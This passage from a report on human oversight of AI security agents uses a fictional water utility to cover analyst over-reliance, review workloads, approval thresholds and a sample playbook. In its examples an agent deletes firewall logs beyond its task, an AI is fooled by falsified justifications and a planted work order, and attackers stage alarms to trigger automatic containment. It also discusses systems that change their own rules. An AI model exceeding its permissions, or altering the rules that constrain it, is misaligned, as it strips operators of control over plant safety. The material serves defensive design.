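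Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst saw only one email of each falsified kind, and the whole collection contained just 11 real attacks. The analysts were also new to the agent, so the results can't show whether months of use would make them more or less careful. It is also easier to judge an email than a countermeasure in a plant, since most of the evidence is in the email.

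### What analysts say and what they do

Security staff know that people can rely too much on AI. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost all interviews, practitioners rated over-reliance highest among five risks of language models. A few admitted that they don't always check the model's output. They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. Some also mentioned feeling less responsible when an AI shares the decision.

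One SOC manager predicted that people might skip reviews because the tool works well, and keep skipping them until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. An analyst predicted that skills would erode too, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, people who began with the AI improved when they later worked alone, which suggests that they can also learn from an assistant. But a half-hour session is too short to show whether skills fade over years.

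Interviews are weak evidence of behaviour. People may understate how often they skip a check, and Thurner and colleagues had themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks. A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would give analysts more to review, yet practitioners also named heavy workloads as a cause of unchecked acceptance. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought junior staff benefit most from using one, and the analyst on duty at night may well be junior.

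Analysts' query logs show a different pattern. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands found during investigations, typically what a command does, and in 22% they asked for help with writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to understand evidence and make the decisions themselves.

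That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. If the model explains that a command is a harmless backup routine, the analyst has in effect received a verdict without asking for one. The researchers did not measure whether the answers or the analysts' decisions were correct. Participants were volunteers in a pilot project, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. The model also had no access to the company's security systems and answered only when an analyst queried it, whereas Bono's agent showed a verdict on every email. Analysts who rarely ask for a verdict may still follow one that appears automatically.

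### How many requests can one shift review?

Even a careful analyst needs time for each request. If an AI sends R requests per hour and a proper review takes m minutes, the number of analysts who must do nothing else is

N = R × m / 60

Suppose the utility's contractor has one analyst on the night shift, who needs six minutes to review a request properly by reading the evidence, checking the account's history and calling the shift operator. On a quiet night the agent sends two requests an hour, which is 12 minutes of work. During an intrusion it sends 20 an hour, which is 120 minutes of work and would take two analysts. The analyst can give each request three minutes, review half of them properly, or let them wait.

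Six minutes is an assumption, but not a generous one. Bono's analysts needed about two minutes per email. (His table labels the times as seconds, but only minutes are plausible for opening and reading the files.)

Waiting times become a problem well before the analyst runs out of hours. If requests arrive at random and review times vary a lot, the average wait before a review begins is roughly

W = m × u / (1 − u)

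where u is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up. With six-minute reviews, the results for one analyst are:

| Requests per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 10 or more | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

Real attacks are harder on the analyst than the modeled ones because requests come in bursts. If an agent asks to isolate 12 machines at once, the last request waits 66 minutes before its review starts.

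Whether a wait for review is acceptable depends on the plant. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid operators calculate a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. For example, if overdosed water would reach the first homes in 40 minutes and a technician needs 25 minutes to reach and close a valve, the last time to decide is 15 minutes away. An analyst who is busy with reviews 80% of the time will on average start too late.

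Having enough people to review every alert reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce the number of attacks detected. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a detection system that catches 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 14.3% of harmless cases. When analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks review every alert, the false alarm rate falls to 0.7% and the detection rate falls to 88.5%. These figures are calculated from assumed accuracies, not measured in a test of people. Still, reviewers who can only dismiss alerts can't find an attack that the system missed, and they will sometimes dismiss a real one.

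### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Explanations are the remedy that vendors and practitioners turn to most readily, but the evidence for them is poor. The analysts in Bono's experiment could read a justification for each verdict and still missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared. The experiment did not separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, so it can't show that explanations make things worse. But Thurner and colleagues interviewed an engineer who warned that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion, and Bono's falsified justifications were arguments of that kind.

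Reviewers also can't tell from an explanation what it leaves out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by an AI often omitted critical details or contained inaccuracies. If the utility's agent summarises the intrusion and leaves out a connection to the operator screens, a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about it. Links to the original log entries help more than extra prose if the reviewer has time to open them. Singh and colleagues recommend this design, although they did not test it.

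**Confidence scores.** How certain the AI sounds influences people. In the phishing task by Tariq and colleagues, a definite answer raised the odds that a participant would follow the AI nearly fivefold, whether or not the answer was correct. Accurate confidence scores could therefore direct reviewers' attention to the doubtful cases, but inaccurate ones would spread errors. The overall accuracy figure that Bono gave his analysts could not show them which one in 20 cleared emails to distrust, because it was the same for all of them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how such signals change analysts' decisions, particularly when a missed attack costs much more than a false alarm. Until there are more, a utility should compare the scores with the outcomes of its own past alerts before showing reviewers the scores.

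Reviewers can record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying the AI's output reduced over-reliance but sometimes made people ignore good advice. The method doesn't remove the bias, since the medical experts also formed their own estimates first and still gave up correct ones, but it leaves a record of disagreements that a supervisor can follow up. Some railway operators are exploring the reverse arrangement, in which a person proposes a new schedule and the AI checks it. At the utility, the shift operator could likewise propose how to isolate the workstation and have the AI look for side effects. That takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits the few decisions that affect the water.

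Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues about requiring two people to approve a playbook before its release. None of the studies here tested two reviewers on live decisions, but Bono's figures allow an estimate. Analysts who saw the AI's false verdict missed 46% of attacks, and those who never saw it missed 17%. Suppose that two analysts make their errors independently and a case stays open if either suspects an attack. If both have seen the verdict, they would jointly miss 21%, which is still more than a single analyst who never saw it. If only one has seen it, they would jointly miss about 8%.

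The second reviewer should therefore work from the evidence without seeing the AI's conclusion. The estimate is optimistic, because some attacks fool everybody and two people's mistakes are rarely independent. Reviewing without the AI also produces false alarms, since analysts who worked that way suspected about a third of the harmless emails. A second AI model is cheaper than a second person, but the same cover story may fool both models.

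An outside reviewer with different information can be more useful than a colleague on site. CERT Polska, for example, suspected an attack where the Polish plant's own staff had blamed a contractor.

Queue arithmetic strongly supports sending reviewers fewer requests, and so does Bono's experiment, where a shorter queue produced most of the gain in productivity. But if the AI shortens the queue by clearing cases itself, nobody checks those cases for errors. It is safer to combine requests that depend on the same judgement, so that isolating 12 laptops with the same malware takes one six-minute review instead of 72 minutes of reviews. Operators can also drop the approval requirement for low-stakes, reversible actions where approval isn't worth the delay. Checking a sample of the AI-cleared cases each week would help operators estimate how many real attacks the AI is closing by mistake.

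**Independent readings.** With all the other remedies, the reviewer still relies on the same data as the AI. If an intruder has altered the readings on the operator screens, the AI and the analyst will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. At Petro Rabigh, the screens looked normal during the emergency shutdown. Readings from a gauge on the pump or a chlorine test of a water sample don't pass through the same computers, so the shift operator can use them to check both the AI and the screens.

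According to Mussi and colleagues, power grid engineers also test a proposed action in a simulation of the network before they carry it out. The simulator needs correct input, but it calculates the consequences from a model of the grid, so a fluent justification doesn't affect the result. The experiments above did not measure how much either kind of check improves human review, so the case for them is an engineering argument. A reading from the pump can show that the chlorine level is normal, but not whether an intruder is still on the engineering workstation.

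## Which actions may be automated, and which need a person's approval?

An AI may act without approval when acting needlessly would do much less harm than acting late, and when people have set in advance what the AI can do. At the water utility, that covers isolating an office laptop and closing the remote-access gateway for a limited time. Cutting off the operator screens or rebooting a dosing controller needs a person's approval. Actions that could injure someone also need protection that works even if the AI and the reviewer are both wrong.

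### Acting at once or asking first

Suppose an AI responds to an alert by proposing to isolate a machine. The alert is real with probability *p*. If it is false, isolating the machine is needless and does harm *C*. If it is real, waiting for approval gives the intruder time to do extra damage *D*. The reviewer wrongly approves a share *a* of needless isolations and stops the rest.

Software that acts at once loses (1 − p)C per alert on average, because it also isolates the healthy machines. Software that asks first loses pD + (1 − p)aC. Acting at once is better when (1 − p)(1 − a)C is less than pD, which means

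p > C(1 − a) / (C(1 − a) + D)

A reviewer who approves everything has a = 1, so the threshold drops to zero and asking for approval only adds the loss from the delay, pD. The formula leaves out needed actions that the reviewer refuses. Counting them would lower the threshold.

### How often an alert is real

The figures in this example are invented. Out of 10,000 events on the utility's network, 10 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events. That produces 9.5 real alerts on average and 99.9 false ones, so p is 9.5 / 109.4, or about 8.7%. Many people would guess close to 95% because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

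Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a detector far more than its detection rate does. Likewise, for the utility, catching all 10 attacks would raise p only to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

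If an office laptop is isolated needlessly, an employee loses some hours of work, whereas a delay in isolating it may let ransomware spread. Needlessly isolating the operator screens may force the utility to stop treating water because nobody can see the process.

| | Office laptop | Operator screens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a needless isolation (C) | $200 | $2,000,000 |
| Extra loss if approval delays a needed isolation (D) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
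| Threshold if the reviewer stops every needless isolation (a = 0) | 1% | 80% |
| Threshold if the reviewer approves half of them (a = 0.5) | 0.5% | 67% |
| Better choice at p = 8.7% | Act at once | Ask |

The same alert therefore justifies automatically isolating the laptop but not the screens. To reach 80% for the screens, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 4,200 harmless events.

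### When the reviewer refuses a needed action

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. Suppose that a reviewer refuses a share b of the needed actions, and that an attack nobody contains costs M. When the alert is real, asking now costs

D′ = (1 − b)D + bM

on average. The threshold formula stays the same, with D′ in place of D. Because M is normally larger than D, the threshold falls. With b = 0.1 and M = $5,000,000 for the operator screens, D′ is $950,000, and the threshold drops from 80% to 68%, or from 67% to 51% if the reviewer also approves half of the needless isolations. Bono's analysts came close to that last combination when they reviewed an AI's "malicious" verdicts on emails.

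A poor reviewer therefore strengthens the case for automation, but also the case for taking no action on the machine. The table compares the average losses for the operator screens at p = 8.7%, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, with the loss set to zero when the software contains a real attack immediately.

| Response to the alert | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Isolate the screens at once | $1,826,000 |
| Ask the reviewer | $996,000 |
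| Leave the screens connected | $434,000 |

At this probability, the AI should keep investigating instead of proposing isolation until the evidence is stronger, because some reviewers will approve even a weak proposal. With these figures, asking for approval is better than leaving the screens connected once p exceeds about 20%, and isolating them immediately is better than asking once p exceeds 51%.

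According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), older research on software that shares control with its user compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies a similar idea to security alarms. It proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

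### Where the calculation fails

The least reliable number is p. If only one event in 10,000 were malicious, p would be 0.94%, just under the laptop threshold, and asking a person would become the better choice. That error would cost only about $10 per alert, because the two options cost nearly the same close to the threshold. Using one value of p for every night is more dangerous. If 100 events in 10,000 were malicious, as during a wave of attacks, p would be 49%. An AI that acts on last year's average would be too slow during such a wave, and too aggressive on a day when contractors are changing the network.

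The other numbers also depend on p. Axelsson cites research on industrial plants to argue that operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. A reviewer who has seen ten false alarms in a row may refuse the next request without reading it, which raises b. A real alert can also lead to the wrong action. Models in Barnes's simulation often took containment actions against harmless targets during a real attack. The formula should therefore use the probability that this action against this machine is needed, which is lower than the probability that an attack is under way.

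Attackers can also set off alarms on purpose. An intruder who learns that the software isolates any machine showing signs of ransomware can fake those signs on the operator screens, causing the utility's own defences to disconnect them. In one researcher's test, faked signs of an attack led Microsoft's Defender security software to disable all 18 accounts in a network domain, including the administrator's. High measured accuracy offers little protection against this, because it is measured on incidents in which nobody was trying to trigger the response.

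The formula also treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how an unreviewed error can make later unreviewed actions more harmful, for example when an agent wrongly marks a server as clean and then restores other machines from it. In its example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and almost all of them when it is 80% of that cost. When the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, every action should be reviewed. The model is conceptual, and its numbers depend on an assumed rate at which errors spread. Its practical lesson is that operators who approve each kind of automatic action separately still need to check their combined effects.

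#### Danger to life

Functional safety engineers set a limit on how often a dangerous event may happen and add protection until the plant stays below it. Actions that could injure people should be judged against such a limit rather than by averages, because savings elsewhere do not justify exceeding it.

Suppose an AI that controls the chlorine pumps makes two wrong changes a year that would overdose the water if nothing stopped them, and the independent safety system fails to stop one in 1,000. Overdosed water would leave the works about once in 500 years, which is 20 times too often if the utility's limit is once in 10,000 years. A reviewer who stops half of the wrong changes would reduce this only to once in 1,000 years.

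Approval therefore can't make this action acceptable. The utility has to keep the AI away from the pumps or put stronger fixed limits around them. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Those functions must not share sensors, accounts or networks with the AI, or a single failure could disable both.

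### Sorting the utility's actions

Few operators will have reliable figures for C and D, so most will sort actions by properties they can judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses five: how much harm a wrong action would do, whether and how fast people can undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether something independent of the AI can check the action, and whether an attacker can influence the data behind it. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because a mistake that people can undo is only a setback.

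This table applies the first three to the water utility. The last column shows how a person would oversee each action.

| Action | Harm if needless | Can people undo it? | How long can it wait? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts and gather logs | Very low | Yes | Seconds | Out of the loop, with regular sample checks |
| Close an alert about the engineering workstation | A missed intruder | Only if somebody looks again | Hours | In the loop |
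| Block an outside internet address | Low | Yes, in seconds | Seconds | On the loop, with automatic expiry |
| Isolate an office laptop | Low | Yes, in minutes | Minutes | On the loop |
| Close the remote-access gateway | Moderate; off-site staff can't help | Yes, in seconds | Minutes | On the loop with automatic expiry; in the loop while a vendor is working on the plant |
| Isolate the engineering workstation | Moderate; engineers can't change the controllers | Usually | Minutes | In the loop until staff have tested automatic restoration |
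| Cut off the operator screens | High; the process runs unseen | Yes, but not what happens meanwhile | Minutes | In the loop; the shift operator decides |
| Reboot a dosing controller | High; possible injury | Not reliably | Varies | In the loop; shift operator and safety engineer |
| Wipe machines or restore them from backup | High; loss of data and evidence | No | Hours | In the loop; two people |
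| Shut the dosing line at a set chemical limit | Moderate; a short interruption | Yes | Seconds | Out of the loop, through the safety system and never through the AI |
| Widen the AI's own permissions | Potentially any of the above | Not reliably | Days | People only |

Ghanem would let software isolate a production host without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. The table applies that condition to the engineering workstation. The test matters because reconnecting a machine does not always return it to its earlier state, as the restart at the Hatch nuclear plant showed.

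The hardest case is an urgent action that has severe consequences and that nobody can undo or check independently. Under Ghanem's criteria, when there is too little time for a proper review, the operator can either automate the action within strict limits or not give it to the machine. For the chlorine pumps, it is sensible not to give the machine control and to rely on the safety system for the seconds before people can respond.

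Ghanem argued for the five criteria but did not test them in working SOCs. The criteria also let the organisation's accountable owner decide what "high" and "low" mean. The table's ratings are judgements about one fictional plant. In a refinery, where a controller may hold a reaction within safe limits, isolating the engineering workstation could need a much stricter rating.

### Four modes of oversight

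Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth mode to the three in the table, human in command, in which people set the limits in advance. They recommend full automation for routine operation and instant physical stabilisation, on-the-loop supervision for predictive maintenance and steady operation, in-the-loop approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service, and human in command for crises. For water systems, they favour supervision for routine inspections and approval for any intervention that affects safety or the continuity of supply.

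The table of actions matches Sharma and Pursiainen's approach on the operator screens, the dosing controller and restoration from backup, but differs on containment during an attack. They give people more control as events become less routine, which suits the robots and drones their paper mainly discusses. An attack on office laptops is not routine either, but fast, reversible containment may still be better than a queue of approval requests. They allow for this by letting several modes operate at once and a system switch between them.

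In practice, human command is a layer above the other three modes, since someone has to decide which actions belong in each and when an action moves from one to another. For example, if the utility requires approval to close the gateway while a vendor is working on the plant, a person has to enter the maintenance window in the calendar, and the AI must not be able to change it.

Labels for automation modes vary enough to cause trouble in a contract. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) has five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full automation. It calls the fourth "human-in-the-loop", although AI agents at that level carry out defined tasks and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. A utility that expected such a product to request approval for each action would be mistaken. The contract should list the actions and state what happens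 before each one.

### Who sets the boundary

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and they leave it to people to decide when an action needs approval. The agent should not make that decision because, if a false maintenance record has misled it about an attack, it may be just as wrong about the risk of its own response. It might describe cutting off the operator screens as a minor network change, and if the approval rule relied on that description, the analyst would never receive a request.

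The boundary therefore belongs in ordinary software that the AI model cannot alter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The software first blocks any proposed action on a list of forbidden ones, then allows any on a list of low-risk ones. It sends all other actions to a person, including any that nobody thought to list. The paper warns that sorting actions too coarsely blocks safe ones, while sorting them too finely makes the lists hard to maintain.

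The highest of the three levels in *Self-Healing by design* (2026) lets a cyber defence system make high-stakes decisions without human intervention and change its own predefined rules to respond faster. Letting a system change its own rules conflicts with the Directorate's advice to forbid agents from modifying their own privileges. It also removes the main assurance that the table of actions gives, because the permission to isolate a laptop would no longer have a fixed meaning. Ghanem lets only people change the permitted actions or retrain or replace a model.

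Commercial products may automate actions under conditions that the operator did not choose. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device automatically only when its confidence reaches a level that the company keeps at 99% precision, meaning that 99 of 100 such verdicts are correct. The feature currently covers workstations. A plant's operator screens may well run on ordinary Windows workstations, which could also qualify for isolation if the utility has enrolled them in the product.

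The utility should exclude the screens from automatic containment, even though the threshold formula would favour isolating them at p = 99%. That figure is Microsoft's own, describes the product in general rather than one plant, and can't account for staged alarms. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can set the level of automation for each group of devices and exclude a group from automatic containment. The "Semi" setting still permits automatic attack disruption without manual approval, though an administrator could easily assume the opposite from its name.

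### Containment that lapses

A time limit makes a needless action cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that needlessly closing the gateway costs $1,000 an hour because vendors can't log in, and that delaying a needed closure costs $50,000. If no one has to review the closure, the gateway may stay closed for an eight-hour shift, so C is $8,000 and the threshold is 14% with a perfect reviewer. At p = 8.7%, the software should ask for approval. If the closure lapses after an hour unless the analyst confirms it, C is $1,000 and the threshold falls to 2%, so the software may close the gateway at once.

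The calculation assumes the analyst looks at the alert within the hour. If the attack is real and the analyst is asleep, the gateway reopens and the intruder can return. The software should therefore alert a person when it acts and call a second person well before the time runs out. An intruder who knows the time limit can also wait for the gateway to reopen.

If nobody responds, whether an automated measure should stay in place depends on whether wrongly keeping it or wrongly lifting it would do more harm. An office laptop can stay isolated until someone checks it, because one employee losing a morning's work does little harm. A measure that affects the operators' view of the process should expire, since the shift operator can lose track of a tank level within minutes. Many products have a single default for all devices, so the utility has to check that default before switching the feature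 on.

Microsoft's device isolation has an automatic release, and security staff can also lift it. In a case Microsoft published, an employee at the direct-selling company QNET opened a malicious file. Microsoft Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alert, including 102 seconds to reach its decision. Few analysts could have reviewed the evidence properly in that time. But Microsoft chose the case to promote the feature, and the case doesn't show how often the software isolates healthy machines or how long they stay cut off.

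The time limit can also apply to the AI's permissions. The Directorate and its partners advise against letting an agent delegate its permissions to another agent without an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. At the utility, an agent might receive a one-night permission to close the gateway while an attack warning is in force. When the permission expires, somebody has to decide whether to renew it.

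### Two people for the worst actions

On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American medical technology company. A week later, CISA (2026) urged organisations to secure the software they use to manage their computers centrally, because attackers were misusing it. One recommendation was to require approval from a second administrator's account before sensitive or high-impact changes, such as wiping devices.

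The same rule limits what an AI agent can do if an attacker takes it over. The agent can propose wiping 300 machines, but the software won't proceed until two people approve, and they must use separate accounts that the agent can't use. An intruder who has stolen two administrators' passwords would still satisfy the rule, because the software only checks that two accounts have approved.

Requiring approval from two reviewers instead of one stops more needless actions but also blocks more needed ones. If each reviewer wrongly approves half of the needless actions and refuses a tenth of the needed ones, and their errors are independent, together they approve 25% of the needless actions and refuse 19% of the needed ones. That makes sense for wiping machines or restoring them from backup, where a needless action destroys data and a refusal usually only causes delay, but not for isolating laptops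 during a ransomware outbreak. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks for human approval of destructive or irreversible recovery steps, including system restoration, though it does not specify two people.

The Directorate's joint guidance suggests that several AI agents should approve moderate-stakes actions, and that high-stakes actions should need a person's approval as well. Using several agents works only if they make different mistakes. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checking model misses the first model's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from other sources. A result of 1 means that the two models fail independently. If the checker misses 40% of the first model's errors but only 20% of the others, the result is 2, and the checker's approval is worth much less than it appears. Buying the second model from a different company doesn't guarantee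 that it will make different mistakes, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

### Widening autonomy by evidence

The Directorate and its partners recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with limited access and receives more as its results justify it. They also want operators to withdraw access after failures. At the utility, the agent might first only recommend isolating office laptops, then isolate them after approval, and later do so on its own. Each step would cover one kind of action. A good record with laptops is no evidence that the agent can make correct decisions about the operator screens, because those decisions depend on what is happening to the water.

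The amount of evidence required depends on the threshold. If 14 proposals in a row turn out to be needed, the utility can be about 95% confident that more than 80% of such proposals are needed. For the same confidence that more than 99% are needed, it would have to see 299 in a row. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and that the AI and the network stay the same.

No utility will see 14 genuine attacks on its operator screens. Real evidence is scarcest for the actions with the highest thresholds, so those actions will probably need a person's approval for as long as real incidents are the only evidence. For office laptops, which needed a threshold of only 1%, a few months of recorded proposals may be enough evidence to remove the approval requirement.

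The utility should also discount part of its record of the AI's past results after any change to the AI. Ghanem advises measuring again whenever an organisation replaces or retrains a model, since the new version may make different mistakes. Vendors sometimes update a model without much notice, so the utility could be relying on results from the old version. The agent should go back to asking for approval until staff have checked the new one.

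An AI agent's permissions can be reduced automatically, but only a person should decide to increase them. The Directorate and its partners advise operators to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Ghanem wants a record of who approved any increase. At the utility, that person should be the manager who will answer for the result, who should consult the shift operator and the safety engineer on anything that could affect the water. Pressure for an increase will usually come from a SOC with too many approval requests, which is a good reason to look for safe actions to automate but doesn't make the remaining actions safer.

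## How are the safeguards written into a playbook?

The utility needs to write each safeguard into both the playbook and the software's permissions. People use the playbook to see who decides and by when, and the permissions stop an AI agent that doesn't follow it. Every step also needs a version that works without the AI, which may be wrong, out of service or under an intruder's control.

### What each step contains

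A person who finds a gap in a playbook can phone a colleague. An AI agent may fill the gap with a guess, and so may a tired analyst at 3:00. For each step that involves an AI, the author should write down:

- the trigger, described as it will look on the screen
- the evidence someone must check before acting
- what the AI may do by itself and what it may only propose
- the person who decides, with a phone number
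- the deputy, and how long each of them has
- what happens if neither answers
- how to undo the action
- what the software and the staff record

Playbook writers often leave out some safeguards. In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022), 12 employees of two organisations each wrote two playbooks, following US government-backed frameworks. Three experienced security managers judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed enough for a real incident. The 12 lowest-scoring playbooks all lacked essential information about whom to contact. Four relied too much on automation. Several, for example, automatically disabled accounts during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators trying to stop it.

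One of the organisations then staged attacks to test the two best playbooks. A junior technician overlooked the alert at least 19 times, partly because they didn't know what it would look like on a new dashboard. Writing "suspicious login detected" as a playbook's trigger may cause the same problem.

The playbook entry for what happens when no one responds is also easy to forget. In a playbook for people alone, nothing happens, but AI software may act, wait or give up, depending on a default the vendor chose.

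### Making the software obey

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a fictional agent that installs software patches. An insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account can write to the whole file system. Removing that write access would have prevented the deletion, but a playbook rule against deleting logs would not have.

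The agencies recommend checking every request at one central point, because a permission checked only when the agent starts may be out of date by the time an intruder exploits it. At the utility, the agent could send a request to close the remote-access gateway, along with its own cryptographic identity. Policy software that the AI can't change would look for that identity in a register of approved agents, check that the action is on the playbook's list and read the maintenance calendar. If the action needs no approval, the policy software would issue a credential that works only for this command and expires after five minutes. Otherwise, it would issue the credential only after the analyst approves from a separate account. The control software would then carry out the command and write the log entry.

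An agent can skip a playbook's approval gate if it already holds an administrator's password, but not if it must wait for approval to get a credential. Short credential lifetimes also limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. An eight-hour credential issued and copied at 3:00 works until 11:00, while a five-minute credential expires at 3:05, although that is long enough to send one harmful command.

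| Rule in the playbook | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The AI never touches the dosing pumps | The agent has no account on the controllers, and the firewall blocks its machine from Purdue levels 1 and 2 |
| The AI may close the gateway for one hour | A fixed script can only close the gateway and start a timer |
| The AI may only propose isolating the engineering workstation | No credential for isolation exists until a person approves |
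| The AI may read plant data | The plant network sends copies outwards and accepts no connection from the AI |
| The AI can't alter the record | The control software writes the log to a server on which the agent has no write access |
| A faulty agent can't flood the analyst | The policy software limits the number of requests per hour |

The outward-only data feed follows a recommendation from CISA and its partners, who want to keep the AI from becoming a permanent route into the plant. The utility should hold the administrator account for the policy software. If the SOC contractor manages both the agent and the rules that restrict it, one stolen contractor account could defeat every safeguard in the table.

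### A playbook for the water utility

This playbook covers suspected misuse of remote access to the engineering workstation, from which an intruder could change how the dosing controllers add chlorine. The limits and times are invented, and a real utility would have to set them with its safety engineer and its drinking-water regulator. Bold type marks the approval gates, which are based on how much harm an unnecessary action would do and whether people can undo it.

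| Step | Starts when | What the AI may do | Who decides | If nobody answers | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the alert | A fixed rule finds a vendor account on the workstation outside booked hours | Collect logs and list every machine the account touched, with links to the records; it can't close the alert | Analyst, within 10 minutes; then the incident commander | Steps 2 and 3 go ahead anyway | Nothing to undo |
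| 2. Test the water | The same alert arrives | Phone the control room | Shift operator reads the gauge on the pump and tests a sample with a handheld kit, within 15 minutes; then the on-call operator | Analyst phones the safety engineer, and the on-call operator drives in | Nothing to undo |
| 3. Cut remote access | The same alert arrives | Close the gateway and disable that one vendor account | Analyst confirms or reopens afterwards. **GATE 1:** if another vendor is doing booked work, the analyst must approve the closure first, within 5 minutes; then the commander | The closure lapses after 60 minutes unless the analyst, commander or shift operator extends it. At Gate 1 the gateway stays open. The account stays disabled in both cases | Reopen the gateway, which takes seconds |
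| 4. Isolate the workstation | Logs confirm the session, and the operator confirms that nobody is halfway through changing a controller | Propose it and show the evidence | **GATE 2:** analyst and shift operator by phone, within 10 minutes; then the commander | The workstation stays connected; the closed gateway still blocks the known route | Reconnect it in step 7 |
| 5. Dose by hand | A reading is outside the limits, or nobody can rule out a changed dosing program within 30 minutes | Nothing | **GATE 3:** shift operator, at once and without asking anyone; then the on-call operator | Automatic dosing continues, and the independent safety system shuts the line at its limit | Return to automatic in step 7 |
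| 6. Compare the programs | The pumps are on manual | Search the logs for other changes | Safety engineer, using an offline laptop and the trusted copy from the safe, before the next shift; then the vendor's engineer on site | Dosing stays manual | Nothing to undo |
| 7. Restore | Programs match the trusted copy, backups are clean, and two samples an hour apart are within limits | Draft the checklist | **GATE 4:** safety engineer and commander, from separate accounts; the manager is deputy for either | Dosing stays manual and the workstation stays off | Go back to manual; keep a copy of the old disk |
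| 8. Report | Analyst confirms the intrusion, or unsafe water has left the works | Draft the timeline | **GATE 5:** commander decides within an hour whether the law requires a report; then the manager | Analyst sends a first notice that the manager approved in advance | Send a correction |

Every step has the same logging entry. The control software records the time, the AI's proposal, the evidence on the screen, the decision and who made it. The shift operator writes pump settings and test results on a paper form, which an intruder on the network can't edit.

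Steps 1 to 3 start together. The security managers who reviewed the playbooks for Stevens and colleagues criticised many authors for listing actions in sequence when people and software could have worked in parallel. If the sample shows that unsafe water has already left the works, the manager also has to decide immediately whether to warn residents.

Suppose the alert arrives at 3:00. The gateway closes within a minute, and at 3:12 the operator samples the water and finds a normal chlorine level. At 3:15 the analyst and the operator agree to isolate the workstation. The sample shows only what the pumps are doing now, and nobody can yet tell whether the intruder changed a dosing program, so at 3:30 the operator switches to manual dosing. At 6:00 the safety engineer compares the programs and finds a changed line that would have doubled the dose when demand rose at breakfast.

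### When the AI is wrong

On another night, the intruder plants a false work order, and the AI classifies the vendor login as authorised maintenance. The AI can't close the alert, because a fixed rule raised it, so the water test and the gateway closure go ahead. If the AI had controlled the trigger, nobody would have investigated. The analyst reads the AI's assessment, phones the vendor using a number from a printed list and learns that nobody is working on the plant. The AI's mistake has wasted a few minutes.

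The AI can also mistake a real repair for an attack, for example if nobody entered an urgent visit in the calendar. The vendor then loses the connection until the analyst phones and reopens the gateway, which is inconvenient but tolerable.

CISA and its partners advise that a plant stop relying on the AI at a certain threshold, and the playbook should also state that threshold as a number. For example, once staff have disproved two of the AI's findings in one incident, the utility might limit the agent to reading logs until the incident is over. Two is an arbitrary number, but without a set number the commander has to argue about the threshold during the attack.

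### When the AI is unavailable

The control software sends the agent a test request every minute. After three failures, the software phones the analyst and the commander, and alerts from the fixed rule go straight to the analyst's phone. A script closes the gateway instead of the agent. The analyst collects the logs by hand, using exact queries from the playbook's appendix.

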